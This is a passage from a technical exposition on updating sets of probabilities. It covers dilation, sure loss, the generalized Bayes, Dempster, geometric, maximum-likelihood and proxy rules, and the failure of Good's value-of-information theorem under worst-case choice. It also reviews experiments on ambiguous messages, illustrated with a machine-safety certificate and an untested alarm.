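| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | Fails |
| Dempster | 1/2 | Fails |
| Geometric | 0 | Holds |

Dempster's rule and the geometric rule both lead to sure loss. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if harm occurs. An operator who uses Dempster's rule would sell it for 0.35 before the report and buy it back for 0.45 after either report, a sure loss of 0.10. One who uses the geometric rule would buy it for 0.30 and later sell it for 0.05, a sure loss of 0.25.

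Dempster's answer can be right after both reports only if, when A is faulty, the diagnostic always names B and also always names C. The geometric rule's answers require it never to name either in that case. The generalized Bayes rule also uses a different $\delta$ for each report, but only to find the ends of a range. If $\delta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, for example, neither report raises the probability of harm above 0.4.

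The certificate fails under the generalized Bayes rule because the operator can no longer rule out a 1/2 probability of harm. It also fails under Dempster's rule, because the operator concludes that the probability is 1/2 and could have predicted this before issuing a certificate based on 1/3. The mistake under the geometric rule is more dangerous, because in a fleet of 300 such machines, about 100 would cause harm, and every one of them would have a harm bound of 0 after its diagnostic report.

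Some decisions do not depend on which updating rule is used. Suppose the diagnostic names B, and a mechanic who wants to find the fault can inspect only one component. Whatever $\delta$ is, the probability of a fault is at least 1/2 for C and at most 1/2 for A, so the mechanic should inspect C. Gong and Meng make the same point about the Monty Hall problem, a game-show version of the puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors. But a mechanic who only wants to prevent harm should still inspect A, because a fault in C is harmless.

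### Why the two narrower rules move in opposite directions

Gong and Meng also describe an imaginary poll before the 2016 US election that asks respondents whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump, and whether they identify as a Democrat or a Republican. Respondents can skip either question or both. There are eight ways to answer at least one question, each given by 10% of respondents, and the remaining 20% answer neither. In total, 30% say they will vote for Clinton and 40% don't answer the voting question, so Clinton's support is between 0.3 and 0.7.

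Suppose we learn that a respondent is a Democrat. Dempster's rule keeps everyone who might be a Democrat, which is 70% of the sample. This group includes the 20% of the sample who certainly support Clinton and another 30% who might, so the interval is 2/7–5/7. The geometric rule keeps only the 30% who called themselves Democrats. A third of them named Clinton, a third Trump and a third nobody, so the interval is 1/3–2/3. The generalized Bayes rule gives 1/6–5/6. The intervals are the same for a Republican because the imaginary data are symmetrical. Learning the respondent's party therefore dilates the interval for Clinton's support under the generalized Bayes rule and, slightly, under Dempster's rule, but contracts it under the geometric rule.

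A change in the response rate can reverse this. Suppose that only 4% answer neither question and that each of the eight other patterns covers 12%:

| | Before | Generalized Bayes | Dempster | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% answer neither | 0.30–0.70 | 0.17–0.83 | 0.29–0.71 | 0.33–0.67 |
| 4% answer neither | 0.36–0.64 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.375–0.625 | 0.33–0.67 |

Now Dempster's rule contracts the interval and the geometric rule dilates it. Gong and Meng prove that in any 2-monotone model with a two-way partition, if either rule dilates an event, the other contracts it.

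The proof compares one rule's bound after "not $E$" with the other rule's bound after $E$. Suppose the geometric rule raises the harm bound after "not $E$". Multiplying its formula by $\underline{P}(\text{not } E)$, which is $1 - \overline{P}(E)$, gives

$$\overline{P}(H \cup E) - \overline{P}(E) > \overline{P}(H)\,[1 - \overline{P}(E)].$$

Rearranging this, and then using 2-monotonicity in its form for upper probabilities, gives

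$$\overline{P}(H)\,\overline{P}(E) > \overline{P}(H) + \overline{P}(E) - \overline{P}(H \cup E) \ge \overline{P}(H \cap E).$$

Dividing by $\overline{P}(E)$ shows that Dempster's rule lowers the harm bound after $E$. The argument also works in reverse, for the lower bounds, and with $E$ and "not $E$" swapped.

Both rules dilate for the untested alarm, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the alarm's credal set is not 2-monotone. The lower probability of "harm or alarm" is 0.5 and that of "harm and alarm" is 0. For 2-monotonicity, their sum would have to be at least 0.51, the sum of the probabilities of harm and of an alarm. The theorem also implies that no 2-monotone set can dilate when the probability of the alarm is exact, because the two rules would then agree, and one rule cannot both dilate and contract the same event.

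### Intervals that are certain to narrow

Gong and Meng are as suspicious of an interval that is certain to narrow as they are of dilation. If every possible observation would exclude the same probabilities, one could exclude them without observing anything.

Dempster's rule can contract even a vacuous interval. Suppose we know only that a test for a dangerous fault is right with probability 0.9. The corresponding belief function assigns 0.9 to "the test is right" and 0.1 to "the test is wrong", with no information about how common faults are. After a clean result, a right test means there is no fault and a wrong test means there is one. Dempster's rule therefore gives a fault probability of exactly 0.1 after a clean result and, by the same reasoning, exactly 0.9 after a warning. A Bayesian would get these figures by assuming that half of all machines are faulty. If 99% are faulty and the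 test is equally reliable for both kinds of machine, the probability of a fault after a clean result is about 0.92, so a harm bound of 0.1 would be far too low.

Like the generalized Bayes rule, the geometric rule leaves a vacuous interval unchanged if the observation has a positive lower probability. Gong and Meng conclude that none of the three rules both avoids sure loss and can narrow a vacuous interval.

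In Caprio and Seidenfeld's example, where Bayesian conditioning is certain to narrow an interval, the set contains one distribution for every prior probability of harm strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The possible observations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each matched with a different fraction in that range. The distributions also disagree about how strongly each observation bears on harm, and this exactly cancels their disagreement about the prior. After observation $n$, they therefore all give harm a probability equal to the $n$th fraction. The set could not include a distribution with a prior of exactly 0.4, because every observation would have to raise its probability of harm, which is impossible. The fractions come arbitrarily close to 0.4 and 0.6, so neither bound is certain to move inward by any fixed amount.

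Caprio and Seidenfeld also state that the geometric rule cannot contract an event for every observation in a partition. The poll is a counterexample, since the interval narrows from 0.30–0.70 to 0.33–0.67 whether the respondent is a Democrat or a Republican. Their proof assumes that no member's posterior is below the geometric rule's lower end, but a member's posterior can be. The statement also conflicts with the theorem on opposite directions, which they reproduce from Gong and Meng.

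Intervals can shrink without any observation. In Morris DeGroot's model of consensus, the members of a group repeatedly replace their probabilities with weighted averages of everyone's until they agree. If the engineers who put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 give one another equal weight, they settle on about 0.027. This nearly halves the upper bound of 0.05, although nobody has learned anything about the machine. Caprio and Seidenfeld include deliberate forgetting among the ways to narrow an interval, because an operator who discards an observation that caused dilation gets the earlier interval back.

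### What the diagnostic might have reported instead

In the fault report, the unknown $\delta$ describes how the diagnostic chooses between two true statements. Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning needs a protocol, a specification of everything one might have learned. The words "B is sound" justify different conclusions under different protocols:

| How the diagnostic works | Probability of harm after "B is sound" |
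|---|---|
| It always checks B and reports the result | 1/2 |
| It names a sound component, B or C | 0 to 1/2 |
| It names a sound component, B or C, or reports nothing | 0 to 1 |

Regular extension gives a vacuous interval in the last row because a fault in C no longer forces the diagnostic to name B. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 in all three rows. This is correct for a diagnostic that always checks B. It causes no sure loss in that case because the other possible report, "B is faulty", would reduce the probability of harm to 0.

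If the diagnostic can stay silent, 1/2 can even be the correct probability of harm after either name. Suppose it names B and C equally often when A is faulty. When B or C is faulty, it names the other of the two half the time and otherwise reports nothing. The probability of harm is then 1/2 after either name and 0 after silence, and the average is still 1/3. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves a much more general result. If the process that generates messages is unknown, one can nearly always find a process under which Bayes' rule reproduces a given updating rule. The instruction to "use Bayes' rule" therefore puts little constraint on how to update until someone has described how the messages arise.

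De Cooman and Zaffalon cautiously assume nothing about the process that makes observations incomplete. This leads to wide intervals, like the vacuous one for the patient whose test result was missing. An operator who wants a narrower interval has to find out how the diagnostic selects its reports.

Whether an update is reasonable can also depend on what the message means. In Gelman's example of the boxer and the fair coin, the probability that the boxer won starts as a vacuous interval. Once the witness reports that the two results match, Dempster's rule changes it to exactly 1/2. Gong and Meng find this reasonable if the witness means that the coin decided the fight. If the witness only saw both results and noticed that they matched, a vacuous interval is more appropriate, because nobody knows how the two are connected.

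Finally, a report may leave some doubt about what happened. Richard Jeffrey's rule handles this by averaging the posteriors, weighted by the new probabilities of the possible observations. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, extend it to credal sets, with new probabilities that depend partly on observed frequencies, and study when dilation, contraction and sure loss occur. Suppose an operator of the untested alarm hears a faint noise and is 80% sure that the alarm sounded. In the earlier notation, where $p$ is the joint probability of harm and an alarm, the probability of harm becomes

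$$0.8 \times 2p + 0.2 \times (0.02 - 2p) = 0.004 + 1.2p.$$

This probability ranges from 0.004 to 0.016, compared with 0 to 0.02 for a definite alarm. At 50% confidence, where the operator started, the probability stays at exactly 0.01.

### Keeping the distributions that predicted best

Dempster's rule has a second interpretation. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members of a credal set that gave the observation its highest probability, and conditions those:

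$$\mathcal{P}_E = \{P(\cdot \mid E) : P \in \mathcal{P},\; P(E) = \overline{P}(E)\}.$$

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maximum-likelihood updating in 1993. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, note that it coincides with Dempster's rule for 2-monotone models. In the fault report example, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only $\delta = 1$ if the diagnostic names B and only $\delta = 0$ if it names C, so harm has probability 1/2 in both cases.

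Outside 2-monotone models the rules can differ. Suppose one engineer assigns probability 0.5 to an alarm and 0.001 to harm given the alarm, while another assigns 0.4 and 0.05. If the alarm sounds, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.05 under the generalized Bayes rule, 0.04 under Dempster's formula and 0.001 under maximum-likelihood updating. Maximum-likelihood updating discards the second engineer's distribution, even though the alarm favours the first by only five to four, which is very weak evidence.

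The rule doesn't prevent dilation with the untested alarm. Every member assigns the alarm a probability of 0.5. Because they all predicted the observation equally well, the rule discards none of them, and the interval becomes 0–0.02 as before. Shishkin and Ortoleva prove the same for messages that may be true or false about a fair draw.

The rule can be relaxed to keep every member that gave the observation at least a set fraction of the highest probability any member gave it. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a rule of this kind in 2007. In the fault report, a fraction of 0.8 keeps values of $\delta$ from 0.6 upwards when the diagnostic names B. The probability of harm is then between 0.375 and 0.5, whether the diagnostic names B or C. Both ends are above 1/3, so the relaxed rule still leads to sure loss. Sure loss disappears once the fraction is 0.75 or lower, and at 0.5 the rule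 keeps every value of $\delta$ and gives the generalized Bayes interval. Another relaxation, relative maximum likelihood, mixes the results of maximum-likelihood and generalized Bayes updating. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) adapts it to 2-monotone models, with Dempster's rule and the generalized Bayes formula of Fagin and Halpern as special cases. Neither relaxation lowers the upper bound of 1/2 on the probability of harm in the fault report. Both dilate with the untested alarm, because every member gives the observation the same probability.

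Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, proposes a rule that never dilates when the prior probability of harm is exact. Conditional maximum likelihood finds the largest joint probability of each possibility with the observation, and then rescales these values to add up to 1:

$$P_C(H \mid E) = \frac{\overline{P}(H \cap E)}{\overline{P}(H \cap E) + \overline{P}(E \setminus H)}.$$

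Tang's main example is a bet on a fair coin, with a message about the toss that may be true or false. The rule leaves the probability of winning at 1/2 because it treats both results alike, but this symmetry disappears when harm is rare. For the untested alarm, the formula gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.0196, whether or not the alarm sounds. The result is always a single number, so there is no dilation, but it is almost twice the prior. The certificate with a threshold of 0.015 still fails, and the operator now also faces sure loss.

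### Proxy updating

Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, start from the requirement that not all news can be bad news. Applied to harm, it means that the harm bound cannot rise after every possible observation. Their proxy rule applies to belief functions. Before conditioning, it splits the probability on each group of outcomes among the possible observations, in proportion to the number of outcomes in the group that belong to each. If $m(D)$ is the probability on group $D$, the new probability on a group $A$ is

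$$m'(A) = \sum_{B} \sum_{D:\, D \cap B = A} \frac{|A|}{|D|}\, m(D),$$

where $B$ runs over the partition and $|A|$ is the number of outcomes in $A$. Each observation then has an exact probability, and conditioning is straightforward.

In the fault report, the probability of 1/3 on "A is faulty, and the diagnostic names B or C" splits into 1/6 for each name. After either report, the probability of harm is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, as before, so the certificate with a threshold of 0.4 holds. In the poll, Clinton's support also stays at 0.3–0.7 whichever party the respondent belongs to.

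The proxy rule achieves this in the fault report by setting $\delta$ to 1/2, although nobody knows $\delta$. The value comes from counting outcomes, so it depends on how the modeller describes them. Suppose the diagnostic has two messages for "B is sound" and one for "C is sound", and the modeller lists all three separately. Two thirds of the probability that A is faulty then goes to "B is sound". The probability of harm becomes 0.4 after "B is sound" and 0.25 after "C is sound", so the certificate fails when the diagnostic names B. Gul and Pesendorfer derive the equal division from a condition that the labels of outcomes should not matter, and other weights are possible without that condition.

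The rule also allows the upper bound on harm to fall whatever the evidence turns out to be. In Gul and Pesendorfer's opening example, somebody draws a ball from an urn with unknown proportions of blue and green, then tosses a fair coin. Let the event of interest be "blue and heads, or green and tails". Its probability is at first anywhere from 0 to 1, because the model leaves open how the coin and the ball are connected, but it is exactly 1/2 once the colour is known, whichever colour it is. If this event were the harm, learning the colour would be certain to lower its upper bound from 1 to 1/2. Gul and Pesendorfer accept this because they think that a coin tossed after the draw removes the uncertainty about the ball. An analyst who thinks that the coin and the ball might be connected has no reason to accept the reduced upper bound.

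They also described the rule as conditioning only those original distributions that give each observation the probability obtained by dividing every group equally among its outcomes. Strzalecki and Toikka (2025), in *Corrigendum to "Evaluating ambiguous random variables from Choquet to maxmin expected utility"*, show that this description includes too many distributions. In the ball-and-coin example, it keeps every distribution in which each colour and each side of the coin has probability 1/2, whatever the dependence between colour and coin. This is the same set as for Walley's two coin tosses, and it dilates to 0–1. The proxy rule itself keeps only the distribution in which all four combinations have probability 1/4. To prevent dilation here, the rule has to make the colour and the coin independent as well as fix the probability of each observation.

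The proxy rule does not apply directly to the untested alarm, because no belief function can represent exact probabilities for harm and for the alarm while leaving the connection between them unknown. If the alarm's frequency is completely unknown, the rule does apply, and both it and Dempster's rule keep the probability of harm at 0.01 after either reading. Learning that the alarm sounds exactly half the time would therefore introduce dilation under Dempster's rule, even though that frequency alone is not evidence about harm. Regular extension gives 0 to 1 while the frequency is unknown, and 0 to 0.02 once it is known.

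The generalized Bayes rule, maximum-likelihood updating, Tang's rule and the proxy rule each have their own axioms, so axioms have not settled the choice between these rules. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) derives an updating rule from the principle that no information should be lost or added. In possibility theory, which is related to probability theory, its rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the largest product. The paper does not extend this derivation to lower and upper probabilities. Doing so would require a different measure of how much information an update loses or adds.

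## Whether to accept free evidence

An operator who knows that any reading of an alarm will invalidate a certificate may prefer not to look at the alarm. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an operator with a single probability distribution never has reason to avoid looking when looking is free. Good proved this in 1967, but one step of the proof fails for credal sets.

### Good's theorem

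Suppose someone has to choose an option $a$ from a list. Each option has a utility $u(a)$, a number for how good its outcome is, which depends on facts the person doesn't know. Under a single distribution $P$, they choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Before choosing, they can find out for free which observation in a partition $B_1, \dots, B_n$ has occurred. If $a^*$ is the option they would choose without looking, then

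$$E[u(a^*)] = \sum_i P(B_i)\,E[u(a^*) \mid B_i] \;\le\; \sum_i P(B_i)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid B_i].$$

The equality is the law of total probability applied to utilities. The inequality holds because the best option after an observation is at least as good as $a^*$. The right side is the person's expected utility if they look before choosing, so looking cannot make them worse off in expectation. Looking raises their expected utility if some observation of positive probability would make another option strictly better than $a^*$.

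Suppose that running the machine with 1,000 days of records gains 0.03 a day, while harm loses 1. An operator who never checks the alarm runs the machine, for an expected gain of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. An operator who checks it runs the machine only when the alarm is silent, because the probability of harm after an alarm is 0.15. The expected gain is then 0.9 × (0.03 − 0.0056), or 0.022, so the reading is worth 0.012.

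The theorem assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts or the options, and that the person will condition on what they see and then maximize expected utility.

### The untested alarm as a decision

With a credal set, each option has a range of expected utilities. The best-known decision rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989.

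The untested alarm sounds half the time, and either reading widens the probability of harm from exactly 0.01 to a range of 0 to 0.02. Suppose deploying gains 0.015, harm loses 1, and not deploying is worth 0. Before the reading, deploying is worth 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005 under every probability in the set, so the operator deploys. After either reading, its worst-case expected value is 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005, so the operator declines. Seeing the reading therefore lowers the value of the operator's choice from 0.005 to 0, and the operator would give up as much as 0.005 to avoid seeing it.

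The equality in Good's proof is the step that fails. It guarantees that $a^*$ is worth as much on average after the observation as before. For worst-case values, when the members agree on the probabilities of the observations, there is only an inequality, and it points the wrong way:

$$\min_{P} E_P[u(a)] \;\ge\; \sum_i P(B_i)\,\min_{P} E_P[u(a) \mid B_i].$$

For deployment, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is −0.005, because a different distribution is the worst case after each reading.

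Good's theorem still holds for each member of the set taken individually. If harm occurs only when the alarm sounds, deploying only after silence is worth 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075, so the reading is worth 0.0025. The reading is worth the same if harm occurs only when the alarm is silent. Under the members in between, it is worth less, and sometimes nothing, but never a negative amount. Avoiding the reading is therefore worth twice as much to the operator as the most that seeing it is worth under any single member.

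The wider interval is a problem only if it changes the decision. If the gain from deployment is $g$, the worst-case net gain is $g - 0.01$ before the reading and $g - 0.02$ after it, so the reading changes the decision only if $g$ is between 0.01 and 0.02. With a gain of 0.03, the operator deploys either way.

The worst case is positive exactly when the harm bound is below $g$. An organization that deploys only with a valid certificate at a threshold of 0.015 therefore has the same reason to avoid the reading, even if it has never assigned utilities.

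### Arguments for ignoring the evidence

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld ask which theories of rational choice would have someone pay to remain ignorant. One is the theory that someone with a set of probability distributions should choose by the worst case. The problem can also arise with a single, precise probability function if it is only finitely additive, meaning that its values add up over finitely many mutually exclusive events but perhaps not over infinitely many. Such a function can give an event a lower probability now than it would have after every one of infinitely many possible observations, in which case Good's averaging step fails too.

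Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) that ignoring even relevant evidence can be better than conditioning on it. For example, an operator who ignores the untested alarm deploys and gets 0.005 under every member of the set, while one who conditions on it and then chooses by the worst case gets 0. Part of their argument uses probabilities over the members of the set to work out when updating is better on average. Pedersen and Wheeler object that it is unclear how to interpret such second-order probabilities.

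*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) describes the choice as a game against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the credal set. If the bookie must pick before the reading, the operator's best policy is to deploy regardless of the alarm, because this guarantees 0.005. If the bookie can pick after the reading, deployment could be worth −0.005, so the operator should decline. Conditioning every distribution on the reading and then taking the worst case suits the second game. But the relation between a real alarm and harm doesn't change in response to the reading, so the first game seems to describe the machine better.

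Grünwald and Halpern also relate updating to calibration. A forecaster who announces intervals is calibrated if, across the days on which they announce a given interval, the frequency of the event lies inside it. Harm occurs on 1% of days, so an operator who conditions on the untested alarm and announces 0–0.02 every day is calibrated. An operator who ignores the alarm and announces exactly 0.01 every day is also calibrated, and much more precise. By this standard, conditioning makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

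However, the standard has a weakness because it groups days by what the forecaster announced. If all the harm occurs on days with an alarm, its frequency on those days is 0.02, twice the announced 0.01. Someone deciding about a long run of days may not mind, since the errors cancel, but someone who has heard the alarm and is responsible for today has more reason to care about the 0.02.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory of probability, as Pedersen and Wheeler describe it, prevents strict dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. If the frequency of harm is exactly 0.01 among all days and somewhere between 0 and 0.02 among days with an alarm, Kyburg would keep 0.01, because the second estimate contains the first and so doesn't contradict it. New information from a conflicting group of cases can still make an estimate less precise. The drawback of the theory is that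 it conflicts with Bayesian conditioning.

Kyburg's policy also has a drawback for safety, because it treats an untested alarm like one that tests have shown to be unrelated to harm. After a reading of the dial with a hundred equally likely positions, the interval for the probability of harm runs from 0 to 1, but Kyburg would still use 0.01. That figure is correct on average across readings, but all the harm might occur at the position the dial now shows.

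### How the decision rule matters

Whether dilation gives someone a reason to avoid free evidence depends on how they choose between options that have a range of expected utilities. Some rules can permit more than one option. Levi's rule permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the credal set. A rule associated with Walley permits an option unless some other option has higher expected utility under every member.

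Before the reading, both rules require deployment, since it is worth 0.005 under every member. After either reading, deployment is worth between −0.005 and 0.015, depending on the member, while declining is worth 0, so both options are permissible. An operator who sticks with an earlier choice for as long as it remains permissible will deploy after either reading and lose nothing by taking it. But the rules also permit the operator to decline after either reading, which would again lose 0.005. So although the rules never require an operator to give up value to avoid the reading, they don't guarantee that free evidence is harmless.

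A compromise due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives a weight $w$ to the worst case and the rest to the best case. After either reading, deployment is then worth

$$w \times (-0.005) + (1 - w) \times 0.015 = 0.015 - 0.02w.$$

The operator declines only if $w$ is above 0.75. If $w$ is 0.5, deployment is worth 0.005, the same as before the reading. If $w$ is below 0.5, the reading makes deployment look more attractive, whatever the result.

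| Decision rule | Choice after either reading | Attitude to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Decline | Would pay up to 0.005 to avoid it |
| Equal weights | Deploy | Indifferent |
| Best case | Deploy | Would pay up to 0.010 to see it |
| Levi's or Walley's rule | Either | Depends on which permissible option the operator would take |

The price in the third row applies if the operator values the reading by how good deployment will look afterwards. They would then pay up to 0.010 for a reading that doesn't affect their decision. Deployment minus that price is worth −0.005 under every member, so an optimistic operator can lose as much here as a pessimistic one.

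### An experiment with messages that may be false

Economists call odds ambiguous when nobody knows them. People are ambiguity averse if they prefer bets with known odds, and ambiguity seeking if they prefer unknown odds. If ambiguity-averse people condition every distribution on the evidence and judge each option by its worst case, they should avoid evidence that would dilate their bounds.

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested this in February 2019 with 91 Princeton undergraduates. They left out two subjects who repeatedly gave nonsensical answers, such as preferring a bet with a $20 prize to $20 in cash. The numbers below come from their November 2019 working paper, and the abstract of their 2023 article gives the same main finding.

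Subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and won $20 if they were right. Some urns held 50 balls of each of two colours, and others held 100 balls of two colours in unknown proportion. To measure how much a subject valued a bet, the experimenters showed a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20, and the subject marked the point at which they would rather have the money. The 35 subjects who valued the bet on the known urn more than the bet on the unknown urn counted as ambiguity averse. Another 37 were ambiguity neutral, and 17 were ambiguity seeking.

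In other questions, subjects received a message about the ball's colour before valuing a bet. The computer drew a ball from the urn, then a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, also in unknown proportion. If the chip was one colour, the computer reported the ball's true colour, and if it was the other, the computer reported the wrong colour. Subjects knew this procedure and chose which colour to bet on after seeing the message. To measure the value of the message, the experimenters also offered a choice between no message and a message with a prize up to $5 higher or lower.

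For the known urn, the message should cause dilation. Suppose a subject's credal set puts the probability that the message is true between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that the ball has a given colour starts at exactly 1/2 and ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 after either message. Someone who values bets at their worst-case expected payment would lower their valuation from $10 to $4 whichever message arrived. Ambiguity-averse subjects should therefore value the bet less after a message and pay to avoid messages. Ambiguity-seeking subjects should do the opposite, and neutral subjects should not react. Maximum-likelihood updating leads to the same predictions.

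The results for the known urn were:

| | Ambiguity averse | Neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in the bet's value | $0 | $0 | +$1 |
| Mean change | −$0.56 | +$0.60 | +$2.20 |
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Did not change their valuation | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave the message a negative value | 37% | 43% | 18% |
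| Gave it no value | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Gave it a positive value | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse subjects did not react to the message, and about half gave it no value. A sizeable minority behaved as predicted. But ambiguity-neutral subjects were slightly more likely than averse ones to give the message a negative value, so ambiguity aversion doesn't seem to be why subjects avoided it. Ambiguity-seeking subjects usually valued the bet more highly after a message, as the theory predicts, but most of them would not have paid to receive one.

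Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that errors in the first valuation could distort these comparisons. A subject who overvalues the bet on the known urn will look ambiguity averse and seem to dislike the message. Such errors bias the results toward the theory's prediction, so they can't explain why the prediction failed for the averse group. A subject who undervalues that bet will look ambiguity seeking and seem to like the message, which makes the result for the seeking group less reliable.

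For the unknown urn, the theory makes no general prediction, because the message can narrow or widen the interval. For example, suppose one distribution assigns a probability of 0.3 to red and 0.7 to the message being true, while another swaps the two numbers. If the message reports red, both distributions then give red a probability of 0.5. If it reports the other colour, the interval for red widens from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84. In the experiment, 34% of ambiguity-averse subjects valued the bet on the unknown urn more highly after the message, and 17% valued it less. Among ambiguity-seeking subjects, 59% valued it less.

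Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that ambiguity-averse subjects may use a different updating rule, perhaps one that keeps to a plan made before the message, or may ignore a message that can only make a bet look worse. This selective attention would also explain why subjects did react in other parts of the experiment. Subjects may instead have treated true and false messages as equally likely, but then it is odd that many of them disliked an urn with unknown proportions.

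### An experiment with information that is certainly true

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) obtained a very different result in *A Test of Information Aversion*, using an urn of 21 balls. Five were green and numbered 1, five were blue and numbered 2, and each of the other eleven was either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportion. A bet that the ball has a 3 or a 4 wins with probability exactly 11/21. If the ball is green, its number must be 1 or 3, and the probability of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 11/16. The same range applies if the ball is blue, so learning the colour dilates the probability of winning.

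The 115 participants chose between a bet on one such urn without knowing the ball's colour and a bet on an identical urn after hearing the colour. The second bet paid €0.50 more whatever happened, yet 62% of participants chose the first. Under worst-case choice, this much reluctance doesn't require extreme beliefs. Someone who thinks between four and seven of the eleven balls are green would need a bonus of about €0.48 to accept the information.

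Of the 39 ambiguity-averse participants, 30 gave up the €0.50. But so did 41 of the other 76, so something besides ambiguity aversion must have influenced many of them. The result is also only indirect evidence about refusing free information, because the experimenters announced the second ball's colour before anyone chose and nobody could refuse to hear it. Participants chose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds that paid slightly more.

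In the published version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops attribute the effect to a lost hedge. Before anyone knows the colour, fewer balls numbered 3 means more numbered 4, so the unknown proportion doesn't affect a bet on both numbers. Knowing the colour removes this protection. They also report in the abstract that information of ambiguous reliability did not produce the effect, which agrees with Shishkin and Ortoleva's result.

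An exact probability dilates in both experiments, so people seem to respond to something that the intervals don't capture. One difference is that the information about the colour was certainly true, while the computer's message might have been false, which made it easy to dismiss. The untested alarm is more like the computer's message, because its reliability is also unknown.

### Other experiments on unclear signals

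People don't always dismiss signals of unknown reliability. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) tests whether the value of a bet before a signal equals the average of its values after the possible signals. In one illustration, an urn contains either nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red, with equal probability. The signal is a draw from a second urn, which has the same balls plus either 0 or 45 extra of each colour, and nobody knows which.

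After a red draw from the second urn, the probability of drawing red from the first is between 0.53 and 0.82. After a black draw, it is between 0.18 and 0.47. Someone who uses the worst case would treat a bet on red as having a probability of 0.53 or 0.18, which average about 0.36, below the original 0.5. Good's averaging step fails here as it does under dilation, although this isn't dilation because neither interval contains 0.5. In a laboratory experiment, people who received ambiguous signals departed significantly more from Bayesian updating than people who received signals with known odds.

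Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, also found that people react to such messages. Participants guessed a number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer they came. One message meant that the number was below 50. The range above 50 was split at a known point, and two other messages each meant one of the two parts, but a draw from an urn of unknown composition decided which message meant which part. If the range is split at 90, someone who considers both meanings equally likely should guess 75. Someone who wants to minimize the worst-case expected error should guess about 82, where the expected error is the same under either meaning.

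Among participants who were good at ordinary Bayesian updating, guesses moved significantly in the predicted direction. For those who were ambiguity-averse, part of the shift came from this kind of hedging and a similar part from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an irrelevant number. The messages were useful overall, since they always revealed whether the number was below 50. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore ambiguous messages only when the messages have no value to begin with, which would reconcile their result with Shishkin and Ortoleva's.

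Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, tested 66 students in Japan for dilation. The students priced a bet on a draw from an unknown urn, and then a bet on a second draw after imagining that the first had been blue or white. The theory predicts that students who price the unknown urn below a known one will lower their price further after either colour. Instead, they tended to raise it. This is weak evidence against dilation, because random errors in the first price could produce the same pattern. A student who happened to set that price too low would seem both to undervalue the unknown urn and to raise the price afterwards. The first colour is also evidence about what the urn contains, and a third of the students set a higher price after blue than after white. In a second experiment with real draws, there was again no dilation in the prices, although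 more participants said they felt confused after the second draw than after the first.

In a much larger experiment on advice from an AI system, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) asked 377 people in the US to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21" and could revise their estimate. About half of them knew nothing about the system's accuracy. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved towards the recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points. They moved most when it contradicted a confident estimate and hardly at all when it confirmed one, whether or not they knew the system's accuracy. So people don't disregard a source just because they don't know how it works. But participants gave a single probability each time, so we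 can't tell from their answers whether an interval had widened.

### From how people update to how they should

These experiments measure prices, choices and estimates, not credal sets directly. All three depend on the person's credal set, updating rule, decision rule and attention, so any of these could explain why a subject's price stays the same after a message. Shishkin and Ortoleva's result is therefore evidence against a combination of assumptions that economists often use to predict how people respond to ambiguous messages, but it doesn't identify which assumption is wrong.

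Even a clear finding about how people update would not show how an operator should update. People often make mistakes with known odds too, and that is no reason to abandon Bayes' rule. The experiments are more useful for predicting whether staff will resist a test or disregard its result. They still differ greatly from safety decisions, because most involve small prizes and outcomes that are about equally likely. Someone who ignores a message about a fair draw loses nothing if true and false messages are equally common, but an operator who ignores an untested alarm might be overlooking a doubled risk every day it sounds.

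## Keeping decisions consistent over time

The untested alarm sounds half the time, and whether or not it sounds, checking it widens the probability of harm from exactly 0.01 to a range of 0 to 0.02. As before, deploying gains 0.015 and harm loses 1. An operator who goes by the worst case therefore deploys before checking the alarm but declines after checking it. This violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when it is time to carry it out.

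### Choosing a plan or choosing after each reading

Before looking, the operator can compare four plans. As before, $p$ is the joint probability of harm and an alarm, which can be anything from 0 to 0.01.

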